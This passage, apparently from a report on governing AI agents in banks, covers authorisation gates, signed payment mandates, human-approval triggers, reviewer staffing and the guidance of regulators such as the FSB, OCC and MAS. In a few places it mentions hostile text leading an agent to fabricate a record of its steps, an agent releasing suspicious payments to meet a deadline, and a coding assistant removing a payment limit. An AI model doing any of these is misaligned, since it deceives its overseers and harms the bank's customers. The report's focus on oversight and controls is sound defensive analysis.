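The most common weakness is probably an incomplete policy. The six conditions don't cover timing, so the agent could pay every invoice on the day it arrives, even if the supplier allows 60 days and the office runs short of cash. A bank can reduce this risk by listing what an agent may do and refusing everything else, but the list still has to describe each permitted action in enough detail. A very narrow list will also block useful work, and staff may then ask for wider permissions until the list restricts very little.

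Rules about single actions can miss harmful combinations. For example, an agent with permission to read customer files and email suppliers could send a customer's details to a supplier, even though each permission is reasonable alone. To prevent this, the gate has to keep a record of what the agent has read during the task and restrict its messages accordingly.

The information the gate checks can also be wrong. If someone has replaced a supplier's account number in the accounts system, the invoice will match the record and all six conditions will hold. The agent may also give the gate a false record of its own steps. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper recognises that hostile text could lead an agent to fabricate a record that is internally consistent. He recommends comparing the agent's record with an independent record of the requests it sent. He has a product to sell, but the advice is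 sound whichever software a bank uses. The comparison wouldn't detect a false account number in the accounts system.

Facts can change between the check and the payment. The gate might allow the £9,500 payment at 10:00, the printing company might cancel the invoice at 10:01, and the payment might still leave at 10:05. Two agents working from the same file could also each find the invoice unpaid and pay it.

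*From Tasks to Teams* evaluates systems in which several agents work on financial tasks, and its results suggest that these problems are more than theoretical. It tested six language models on managing finances, automating online shops and carrying out transactions. Its new evaluation method, M-SAEA, exposed agents that relied on outdated information, agents that interfered with one another by acting at the same time, and failures when the software they called was under strain. Ordinary benchmark scores did not show these faults. The paper also reports that the method identified most of the unsafe runs and raised few false alarms, though the method's designers made this assessment themselves. A bank would need its own records, not just test tasks, to learn how often such faults affect its payments.

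Because facts can change after an approval, the bank can make each approval expire after, say, 30 seconds and recheck the most important facts just before payment. As with a daily payment limit, it also has to reserve the invoice and the amount in the same step as the check. These measures don't help if the supplier cancels the invoice by an email that nobody has entered into the system.

Every check adds delay. If each takes a quarter of a second, an agent that makes 40 requests to investigate one held payment will spend ten seconds waiting. That hardly matters for an invoice, but it would be far too slow for many trading algorithms. A bank can apply fewer checks to requests that only read information, but it will then know less about what the agent read. It must also decide what happens if the gate stops working. Halting every agent is safer for payments, but an office that relies on the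 agents may then pay its suppliers late.

Messages are the hardest actions to limit because, unlike payments, they have no amount that a bank can cap. Yet a message that tells a customer "your loan is approved" could do more damage than a £9,500 payment. The bank can control who receives messages, how many the agent sends and whether they include attachments or account numbers. It can also require fixed wording for sensitive subjects such as fees. For anything more flexible, someone has to judge what the message means, and if the bank gives that job to a second language model, the check becomes probabilistic again. The SAFR examples in client engagement mostly avoid the problem by having agents draft material for staff to use.

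### When the agent belongs to the customer

In the cases so far, the bank has owned both the agent and the gate. A customer's own agent is harder to deal with because someone else built it and the bank did not write its mandate. Some customers give their agents the passwords to their accounts. The agent's logins then look like the customer's, so the bank can't apply different limits to the agent.

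On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised customers against giving AI agents the login details for their financial accounts. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, he said that when an agent logs in as a customer, the bank doesn't know whether it has the customer's full authorisation or is following their instructions. He added that many financial institutions had not yet set up terms or channels for agents to use.

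Payment networks are trying to give agents a separate way to identify themselves. FF News reports that Mastercard has worked with two Singaporean banks, DBS and UOB, on payments that use agentic tokens and payment passkeys. An agentic token is a substitute card number issued for a particular agent, which the network can match to the real card. The token lets the network and the bank tell that an agent is paying, and the bank can cancel it without cancelling the card. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the customer unlocks on her device, for example with her fingerprint. Using it is evidence that she approved the arrangement, and she doesn't have to give the agent her password.

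The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 and the SAFR paper also discusses, adds a signed mandate. Suppose the customer wants her agent to pay the builder up to $5,000 when he finishes her roof. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns her request into a structured mandate and shows it to her.
2. She approves it, and her device adds a digital signature, which would no longer match if anyone changed the text.
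3. The agent presents the signed mandate with the payment request.
4. The company that receives the request checks the signature, and the bank gets evidence that an agent is involved and what the customer approved.
5. The bank runs its usual checks and allows or refuses the payment.

If the agent or a criminal changed $5,000 to $50,000 after the customer signed, the signature check would fail. A signature is therefore safer than a shared password. It also gives the bank better evidence in a dispute than the customer's and the agent's conflicting accounts.

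But a valid signature proves only that she approved the text. Suppose the agent pays $4,800 while half the roof is still missing. The token is genuine, the signature is valid and the amount is within the limit. The bank can't inspect the roof, so it can't tell that the agent has broken the most important condition. It also can't see whether she read the mandate before approving it, or whether hostile text on a website influenced the agent. If the builder is a fraudster, she may have signed an accurate instruction to pay him.

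Limits on totals are also hard to enforce. If she has accounts at two banks and the agent presents the same mandate to both, each bank could pay $4,800 and believe that the agent was within the $5,000 limit. To prevent this, either the banks must share a record of how much of the mandate the agent has used, or the mandate must name a single account.

MAS plans to address part of the problem with a "know your agent" protocol in a new phase of SAFR. Banks would receive information on the agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and its reliability. They could then decide what to let it do and give it a dedicated secure channel. For instance, an agent from an unknown developer might be able to check balances, while one with a good record could also make payments. The protocol doesn't exist yet, and it isn't clear how a bank would measure an agent's reliability or who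 would vouch for it.

MAS also plans a sandbox, a supervised setting for experiments, with the Future of Finance Institute. In one of its two projects, an agent would monitor a company's cash, decide when to move money between accounts and move it using tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits in a digital form that programs can transfer. According to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, the company would set the agent's mandate, while the banks would set the controls and their terms for accepting each instruction. A transfer would therefore have to satisfy both the company and the banks. For example, if the company let its agent move up to $50,000 at a time but the bank accepted no more than $20,000 from any agent, the agent could move only $20,000.

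## When a person must approve an action

Some actions are too risky for a gate to allow automatically but too often legitimate for it to always refuse. SAFR's "escalate" verdict sends these actions to a person. This protects the bank only if that person can recognise a bad action and stop it in time.

### Before, during or after the action

An action that needs human approval doesn't happen until somebody agrees to it. Under supervision, which supervisors call a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own while somebody watches and can stop it. A supervised payment can therefore go out when the person watching is away, while one that needs approval waits. In later review, a person examines actions that have already taken effect.

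Suppose the hypothetical bank's payment agent releases ten held payments a minute and starts making mistakes. If a supervisor takes three minutes to notice and stop it, 30 payments will already have gone out. If the bank delayed every release by five minutes, she could still cancel all 30. The bank couldn't delay instant euro payments this way, because they must arrive within ten seconds.

The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA published in July 2026, uses a five-level scale that separates approving an AI's actions from observing them. According to Mondaq's *The Mills Review*, a person signs off key steps at the fourth level, while at the fifth a person observes as the AI executes approved actions and logs them for human review. A log alone only allows review afterwards, so to supervise the agent, the observer also needs a way to stop it and enough time to do so.

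### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent recommends releasing the $4,800 payment to the builder, and the bank asks an analyst to approve it. If she sees only the score of 0.83 and the agent's summary, she can judge whether the summary is plausible but can't check whether it is true. To do that, she needs the invoice, the payment history and the customer's phone number. She also needs to know how builder scams work and have time to phone the customer.

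The analyst must also be free to refuse. A bank's policy can give her that authority while its performance targets undermine it. If her manager ranks analysts by cases cleared per hour, and a refusal takes ten minutes to write up while a release takes one click, she has a reason to release. The Financial Stability Board's June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) described meaningful oversight as requiring the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions.

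Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* distinguishes a stated control from the mechanism that makes it work and the evidence that it worked. At the hypothetical bank, the stated control might be a policy that an analyst must approve payments above $500. The mechanism would be software that blocks each such payment until she approves it. The evidence would include the payments she refused and what she checked before approving the others.

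### The FSB's final text

The FSB published its final sound practices on 15 October 2026. They are a toolkit of 12 practices that firms can tailor to their own risks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), and the FSB cannot require anyone to follow them. CNA reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight depends on how material and risky the use is, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

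The FSB's draft gave examples of where a bank might require a person's approval, including high-risk actions, steps outside the agent's original scope and transactions above a certain value. It also mentioned having two people authorise such transactions, but it named no value, so each bank has to choose its own.

The FSB also dropped a passage from the draft about adapting human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some appeal because a bank gives both employees and agents an identity, a set of permissions and a supervisor, but the FSB now warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, a clerk told to clear the payment queue by five o'clock understands that she should still hold suspicious payments, while an agent might release everything to meet the deadline.

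PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Managers usually relax their checks on an employee who has done well for six months, but the same record is a weaker reason to relax approval requirements for an agent if its provider has since updated the model.

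At least one large bank had objected to the comparison. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, dated 22 July, urged the FSB to focus on whether firms can attribute an agent's actions, hold someone accountable for them and oversee the agent according to risk. The FSB said it strengthened its recommendations on agents partly because of feedback on the draft, and also because of the technology's distinct risks and firms' growing interest in it. That does not establish that JPMorgan's letter caused this particular change.

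### The OCC's framework and the FCA's examples

Component 2.3 of the OCC's November framework covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. Greenberg Traurig report that, under the framework, reviewers may need to understand the case, have the facts and time to judge it, and be allowed to change, refuse or stop the agent's actions. The OCC recognises that oversight may fail if reviewers approve too many actions or if monitoring leaves too little time to intervene. Steptoe also emphasise that staff need a practical ability to intervene when necessary.

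The OCC suggests more direct human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. A basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Examiners may also consider the degree of human oversight when they classify a use, which gives banks an incentive to overstate it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) warns that banks may have to provide evidence of the oversight their risk assessments rely on, such as records of approvals and interventions.

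The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. If a bank's files contained the same statement, an examiner might reasonably ask what the human had changed.

The UK's FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. They include 20 short case studies and are illustrative, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that good practice included clear escalation routes, trained oversight staff and human oversight that was more than a formality. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision.

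According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), one of the better firms kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable. Its chatbot used the list to flag people who might need help from a human adviser. This trigger depends on the customer and applies regardless of the amount of money involved.

### How to set a trigger

For the payment agent, the hypothetical bank might use five triggers:

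| Factor | When the agent must seek approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The payment exceeds $500 | The $4,800 payment to the builder |
| Reversibility | The bank could not recover the money itself | An instant payment to another bank, but not a transfer between the customer's own accounts |
| Novelty | The agent proposes something outside its tested behaviour | Splitting a held payment into two |
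| Customer affected | A mistake would do this customer unusual harm | A $400 payment by someone who lost her savings to a scam last month |
| The model's uncertainty | The evidence conflicts or the score is close to a threshold | The company register lists two builders with similar names |

The bank can work out roughly when approval is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *U* the loss that nobody could recover, *s* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and *c* the cost of a review. Ignoring the inconvenience of delays, the bank should require approval when

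*p* × *U* × *s* > *c*

If a review costs $5 and reviewers stop 80% of wrong actions, *p* × *U* must exceed $6.25 for review to be worthwhile. For the $4,800 payment, that means a chance of a mistake above about 0.13%. A mistaken $50,000 transfer between the customer's own accounts might cost only $20 to undo, so review would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake were above about 31%. A trigger based on amount alone would prioritise the $50,000 transfer for review over the $4,800 payment.

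The formula is less helpful for novel actions because the bank has no past cases from which to estimate *p*. That is a good reason for novelty alone to trigger approval. A language model's stated confidence may be as badly calibrated as the fraud score, so the bank should test it before relying on it. Ordinary code can detect that the register returned two companies, whatever confidence the agent reports.

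JPMorgan Chase recommends that an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact determine whether a person must approve it. It would prohibit some actions outright instead of sending them to a reviewer, which saves reviewers' time. For example, if the payment agent has no reason to change a customer's address, nobody should have to consider its request to do so.

A committee could also underestimate how many actions the triggers will together send to a person. If each of the five applied to 10% of actions, independently of the others, about 41% of actions would need approval (1 − 0.9⁵).

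### The time available for each case

The hypothetical bank's fraud model produces 5,080 alerts a day. Reviewing them at four minutes each takes about 339 hours, which requires 49 reviewers working seven hours each, with no allowance for breaks, sickness or busier days.

Suppose the bank cuts the team to 24. The average time per alert falls to about two minutes, but the cut is unlikely to affect all alerts equally. Perhaps 90% of alerts are easy and take two minutes each, while the other 10% need a phone call and take 22 minutes, which gives the original average of four. The smaller team has 10,080 minutes a day. The 4,572 easy alerts take 9,144 minutes, which leaves 936 for the 508 difficult ones. That is less than two minutes each, too little time for the analyst to phone the customer about the builder.

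If the 24 reviewers kept to four minutes per alert, they would finish 2,520 a day and leave another 2,560 unreviewed. In about four weeks, the backlog would pass 70,000, the size of TD Bank's in 2018. Each alert in this queue is for a payment a customer is waiting to make, whereas TD Bank's alerts concerned completed transactions.

### Whether reviewers correct wrong advice

Even with the full team of 49 reviewers, each sees about 104 alerts a day, of which fewer than two are fraudulent. Someone who released everything without looking would be right more than 98% of the time. This makes the job hard, because people are poor at finding rare things. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching for particular objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

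People judge less accurately when the advice they receive is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly, so they did much better with wrong suggestions but still misclassified more than half of those scans.

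Lending experiments with less qualified participants support the same conclusion. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people online to predict loan defaults and defendants' behaviour before trial with the help of a risk score. The participants could not reliably tell how accurate the score was, and they did not rely on it less when it performed worse. Experienced loan officers might do better, but Citigroup's trader was a professional and still overrode hundreds of warnings without reading them.

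The best counter-evidence comes from staff doing their real jobs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose software had miscalculated some of the risk scores it displayed. The call workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

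*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments, helps to reconcile these results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. But where people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

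None of these studies tested bank analysts reviewing an agent's payments, so their percentages do not apply here. They suggest that review works better when the reviewer knows something the system does not. An analyst who only rereads the agent's summary has little to add, but one who phones the customer can learn that the "builder" contacted her unexpectedly.

### Protection or blame

Critics argue that approval often does more to assign blame than to prevent harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the person beside an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because that person takes the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it. If a bank halves an analyst's team and she approves a fraudulent payment after a two-minute review, she is in this position, because the record shows her name but not the staffing cut.

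*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. It argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed systems. A bank could make the same mistake by giving an agent broader powers because an analyst will approve its actions, without checking whether the analyst catches its errors.

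Banks reply that this is an argument against requiring approval indiscriminately. JPMorgan Chase regards human approval as an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions, but wants to combine it with preventive controls, automated monitoring, sampling and later review. Banks have a financial interest in these other controls because they save money by employing fewer reviewers, but the arithmetic can still support using them.

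Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts contain 60 of the day's 80 frauds. The team of 24 could spend ten minutes on each of these alerts and release the rest. If reviewers catch 80% of frauds with ten minutes per alert and 40% with two, they would stop 48 frauds a day by reviewing the smaller queue, compared with 32 by reviewing all 5,080 alerts. The result depends on these invented catch rates. If two-minute reviews caught 70% of frauds, reviewing every alert would stop 56.

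Staff can check the actions that nobody approved by reviewing a random sample. If 1% of the agent's releases are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, and reviewing it takes 20 hours at four minutes each. Sampling alone suits work that staff can undo. When the agent releases money, sampling finds the error after the money has gone, so the bank also needs hard limits on how much the agent can lose in the meantime.

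AI can also monitor agents and alert a person to problems. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB, in its draft, expected this to be warranted as the number of agents grows, because human oversight does not scale. The person then depends on the monitor to raise the alert, and a monitor built on the same language model as the agent may miss the same problems.

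To find out whether approval adds protection, a bank has to test its reviewers. Both the FSB and JPMorgan suggest looking for people who approve everything, but in this queue a careful reviewer would also approve more than 98% of payments. The bank could instead plant 20 known frauds among each analyst's cases over a month, with safeguards so that no money leaves if an analyst approves one. It could then measure how staffing affects the number of frauds caught. For example, analysts might stop 16 of the 20 when they have four minutes per case, but only eight when the team is halved and they have two.

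## Who is responsible for each layer, and which failures none of them catches

When an analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the cause may lie outside her department. The fraud score may have been too low, the AI agent's summary may have left out a warning, or a manager may have halved her team. Staff in different departments hold the evidence for each explanation, so even if every control has a competent owner, there may be nobody who sees how the controls work together.

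### What each department knows

Banks divide this work differently, and a small bank may give several of these jobs to one person. This is a simplified picture of a large bank:

| Owner | Records it keeps | What it usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Model inventory, validation reports, approved uses and known weaknesses | Today's thresholds, agents' permissions and individual payments |
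| Financial crime | Monitoring scenarios, alerts, investigations and SARs | Whether the employee or agent that released a payment had the authority to do so |
| Payment or trading operations | Limits, thresholds, holds, approvals and refusals | Whether a score of 0.83 still means what it meant at validation |
| Identity and access | Logins, credentials, roles and permissions | Whether a permitted action made sense |
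| Operational risk | Incidents, losses and the controls meant to prevent them | Harm that nobody has reported as an incident |
| Business owner | The system's purpose, costs, targets and customer complaints | How other departments use the same model, data or supplier |
| Internal audit | Audit findings and the evidence behind them | Most of what happens between audits |

The business owner comes closest to being responsible for the whole system. Morrison Foerster report that, under the OCC's November framework, a bank's board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. But the head of payments can be accountable for an agent without access to the records needed to explain its mistakes.

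Suppose the hypothetical bank's payment agent releases the $4,800 payment to the builder, although its mandate only covers payments up to $500. The operations log contains the payment number, the identity team has the agent's credential, and the validation file names the version of the language model that validators tested. If the operations log doesn't include the credential or the version, staff have to match the records by time. The agent releases ten payments a minute, so if two systems' clocks differ by ten seconds, staff could easily match the wrong records.

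A shared case number in every record would solve most of this. Greenberg Traurig advise banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct an agent's important actions, including its inputs, tool calls, approvals, overrides and any changes to the system. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC contemplates an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and fallback arrangements. That would be broader than a model inventory, which would not normally need to list permissions.

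A useful handover of information names the person who must respond and sets a deadline, because sharing information is not enough if nobody has to act on it. Bank of America's validators repeatedly reported missed suspicious activity, but other people controlled the threshold.

Banks also benefit from assigning responsibilities before they start using a system. The UK's FCA found that firms were left with gaps in accountability when they added governance after deployment, according to National Law Review. Some of these firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, so their documentation was also incomplete.

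Evidence is even more scattered when customers use their own agents. If a customer disputes a payment her agent made, the disputes team receives the complaint, but the identity team has the records of how the agent logged in. In the United States, Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers, may decide who bears the loss. Crowell & Moring write that giving an agent access to an account does not by itself settle whether the customer authorised a disputed transfer. Her instructions, the method of access, the agent's operator and the circumstances all matter, so the disputes team needs the identity team's records to answer her.

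### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued its framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. It is mainly about generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 excludes. The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
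| Control | What could prevent an unauthorised or unsafe action | Human oversight, model-risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who is accountable for it | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
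| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

The OCC lists human oversight and cybersecurity twice each. Model-risk management is one of six components under "control", so the OCC evidently doesn't expect validators to manage an agent's risks alone. There is no component for authorisation gates, and an examiner would have to look at them under several headings, such as permitted use, cybersecurity and human oversight.

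The framework is not binding. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, the bank can record an operational loss, as it would if a clerk had made the same mistake. Banks also don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, although Morrison Foerster's summary lists this as an option for boards.

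A "matter requiring attention" is a formal finding that examiners expect the bank to fix. Under standards that the OCC and the FDIC brought into force on 2 November, it requires an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, so a departure from the framework is not enough. According to Crowell & Moring, a possible future violation isn't enough by itself either, but examiners may act on a serious financial risk before any loss occurs. An examiner who found that a chatbot might misquote a fee would probably have to raise it less formally, while a payment agent with no limit on its total spending could justify a formal finding before it made a mistake.

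The OCC wrote the framework for examiners of nationally chartered banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies. State-chartered banks have different examiners, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own framework for them in September.

### Rating what a system can do

The OCC also offers examiners four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out with examples:

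| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with at least some autonomy; large impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly under supervision, or strongly influences a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, decisions on AML alerts |
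| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for credit memos, research assistance |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and exposes no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools, answers to employees' general questions |

Steptoe lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers or the bank's finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its output, and where it came from. The OCC does not turn these into a score or assign fixed controls to each tier.

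Unlike a model inventory, which rates each model, this approach rates each use of a model. Suppose the hypothetical bank uses the same language model to summarise documents for credit memos and to run its payment agent. The summaries would probably belong in Tier 3 and the agent in Tier 1, even though the model's general weaknesses are the same in both. An examiner who asked only how advanced the model was would have no basis for rating the two uses differently.

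The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that starts transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool. Under SR 26-2, a bank could leave that agent out of its model inventory because it only follows fixed rules, but rating systems by their potential consequences would still cover it.

Changing an agent's authority can also change its risk while the model stays the same, as Steptoe point out. Suppose the payment agent wrongly releases one payment in 1,000 and handles 2,000 payments a day, averaging $200. It makes about two mistakes a day, worth $400. If a manager raises its limit and the average payment rises to $4,000, two mistakes are worth $8,000. The validators' error rate of 0.1% might still be correct, but the expected loss has grown twentyfold. (This assumes that the agent is no worse at judging large payments, which nobody has tested.)

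A bank can also misjudge a tool's risk if it classifies the tool by name. The OCC lists ordinary coding assistance in Tier 4, but it lists assistance with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2. A coding assistant that can edit the payment gate's software could remove a limit without sending a payment. Crowell & Moring recommend classifying such tools by their permissions and their possible effect on live systems.

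Tiers are based on consequence, so a Tier 1 rating means that an agent needs strong controls but doesn't measure how well it does its job. The right tier can also change without anybody altering the software. If credit officers stop reading the documents and rely on the AI's summaries, a Tier 3 tool is now strongly influencing loans, which is closer to Tier 2. The business owner is probably best placed to notice, but may have little reason to object because the summaries save time.

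The tiers are also meant for individual uses. Morrison Foerster's summary includes "interdependencies" among the factors a bank may consider, so the OCC has not ignored links between systems. A bank could still rate twenty agents correctly as individual systems without assessing what they could do together.

### The FSB's practices for the whole organisation

Decisions about all of a bank's AI systems have to come from above the department level. The Financial Stability Board addresses them in the first four of its 12 sound practices. In the FSB's June draft, these covered:

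1. Oversight by the board and senior management, so that the use of AI fits the firm's business model, strategy and appetite for risk.
2. Policies and processes for identifying, assessing, monitoring and managing AI risks.
3. Clear responsibilities throughout the organisation.
4. Continuous learning, so that the firm's skills and controls keep up with the technology.

The final October text keeps four practices on company-wide governance, PYMNTS reports. According to InfoCom, it also includes documenting how a firm uses AI and assessing the importance and risk of each use, both at the start and again during its life.

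At the hypothetical bank, the board might allow agents to release held payments but not to grant loans. Management would then assign an owner to each agent and decide who must be told when its limits change. Under the fourth practice, the bank would respond to an incident by changing its controls or training its staff, as well as correcting the payment.

The FSB does not specify which department should own which control. That is sensible because its draft covers firms of very different sizes and allows smaller or simpler ones to use only the practices relevant to them. But a bank could follow all four and still divide the work so that nobody who understands an important change is told about it.

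### Failures between the layers

The next table shows which of the three layers, if any, catches each of eight failures. It assumes ordinary designs, in which validators examine one model at a time, the gate checks one action at a time, and monitoring screens for crimes by customers.

| Failure | Validation | Authorisation gate | Transaction monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud model misses a new kind of scam | May find it once victims complain | Misses it if the payment is otherwise in order | May find the criminal's account later |
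| An agent tries to exceed its payment limit | Can estimate how often this will happen | Stops it | Misses it |
| A gang launders money in small payments | Misses it | Misses it | May find it |
| Operations moves a threshold | Misses it until the next review | Applies the new threshold | Misses it |
| A provider updates a language model | Misses it until someone retests | Stops only actions that break a rule | Misses it |
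| A fixed rule lets payments skip the fraud score | Misses it if nobody listed the rule | Applies the rule | May find the criminal's account later |
| A credit model discriminates | Finds it only if validators compare groups | Allows each decision | Misses it |
| Several agents cause harm together | Misses it if validators test each one alone | Misses it if each limit covers one agent | Misses it |

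The first three failures each have a natural owner. The other five fall between departments. All the figures in the following cases are invented.

#### Operations moves a threshold

The fraud-operations manager raises the lower threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 to shorten the queue. Daily alerts fall from 5,080 to 2,680, and the frauds among them fall from 80 to 62. Analysts stop 80% of the frauds they see, so about 14 more get through each day, costing about $29,000 at $2,000 each. The bank saves only $12,000 a day by avoiding 2,400 reviews at $5 each.

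The manager sees a shorter queue and may consider the change a success. The validators see no change, because the model gives every payment the same score as before. Its AUC and the population stability index for its scores are unchanged. Their file still records that the bank flags 80% of frauds, but the live figure is 62%.

Operational-risk staff could notice the rise in losses, but only after victims complained, and the staff might blame a new scam. The operations team, which made the change, could report it immediately. The simplest handover is a range agreed in advance. For example, the manager might move the threshold freely between 0.68 and 0.72 but need new figures from the validators to go outside that range. Software could also compare the live setting with the approved one every night and send any difference to both teams.

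#### A provider updates a model

The payment agent runs on a language model that an outside company hosts. After an update, the agent starts skipping the company-register lookup in 5% of cases. It still answers quickly, so the technology team's screens show a healthy system. According to National Law Review, the OCC recognises that a system can work normally in the technical sense while taking harmful actions.

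The gate would stop these releases if it required proof of the lookup, but not if it checked only the amount and the mandate. The bank can also detect the change by running a fixed set of test cases every morning. With 200 cases, it would almost certainly see at least one skipped lookup. If the update had caused the fault in only 0.5% of cases, the bank would have about a 63% chance of seeing it on a given morning, so it might need several days to detect it.

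Advance notice of material changes would be better. The OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require it, but the notice often goes to the staff who manage suppliers. They need to pass it to the validators and the business owner, who can lower the agent's limit until the agent passes the tests again.

Even with a good contract, a bank can be unaware of AI it depends on. Greenberg Traurig describe "nested" arrangements, in which a bank buys software from a vendor that relies on another company's AI. The bank has no contract with the second company and may not know it exists. The vendor might also add AI to a product the bank has used for years, leaving validators with no entry in the model inventory to update. The bank remains accountable in both cases, so it should ask vendors which AI providers they depend on and repeat its own tests whether or not anyone announces a change.

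#### A fixed rule falls outside the model inventory

To speed up payments, the bank's software skips the fraud model when a customer has paid the same person before. This rule is a single line of code, not a model, so it isn't in the validators' inventory. A fraudster persuades a customer to send him $1 as a "test". The next day she sends him $9,000, and the fraud model never scores the payment.

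Suppose a bank's fraud model would flag 80 of a day's 100 fraudulent payments, but 12 of those 80 skip the model because they go to people the victims have paid before. The bank then flags only 68. The validators would miss the difference if they tested the model on every past payment, including those that skipped it in live use.

Staff who handle fraud claims could spot the pattern, since many victims would mention a small first payment. Internal auditors could find the rule by tracing payments through the whole system. To close the gap, operations should keep a register of the rules that decide what happens to a payment, with an owner and a reason for each, and tell the validators every month how many payments skipped the model. The validators needn't treat the rule as a model, but they need to know that their test results apply only to the payments that reach the model.

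#### A credit model discriminates while every loan is properly authorised

A bank can treat each applicant consistently and still produce unequal results. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) shows how this could happen to people with "thin files", meaning little credit history. The three researchers work at Santander's AI laboratory, but the paper is a research proposal and does not represent the bank's practice or position.

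In their example, the lender is less certain about applicants with thin files and lowers their scores to be cautious:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose estimated creditworthiness follows the same bell curve among people with long credit histories and people with thin files, with an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 50. The lender deducts 10 points from people with long histories and 40 from people with thin files, and approves scores of 680 or more. It approves about 58% of the people with long histories and 34% of those with thin files, although both groups are equally creditworthy on average.

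A check that people with the same cautious score receive the same decision would not detect a problem. Neither would the gate, because an authorised system approves or refuses each loan within its limits. There is no reason for AML monitoring to examine refused loans.

If thin credit files are more common in one ethnic group, the lender will refuse more of that group's creditworthy applicants, even though a thin file is not the same as race or national origin. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a lender's legal exposure can depend on its pattern of outcomes. How far American law covers unintended effects is disputed, so a bank would need legal advice on its own case.

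Fair-lending staff in the compliance department are the most likely to detect the problem, because they compare approval rates across groups. They need the final decisions as well as the scores, including cases where a loan officer overrode the model. Compliance should also, in turn, report its findings to the model's owner and set a date for a response. The owner might then use other evidence, such as rent payments, to reduce the uncertainty. Removing the deduction would be simpler, but the lender may have good reason to be cautious about applicants it knows little about.

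#### Several agents stay within their limits but cause harm together

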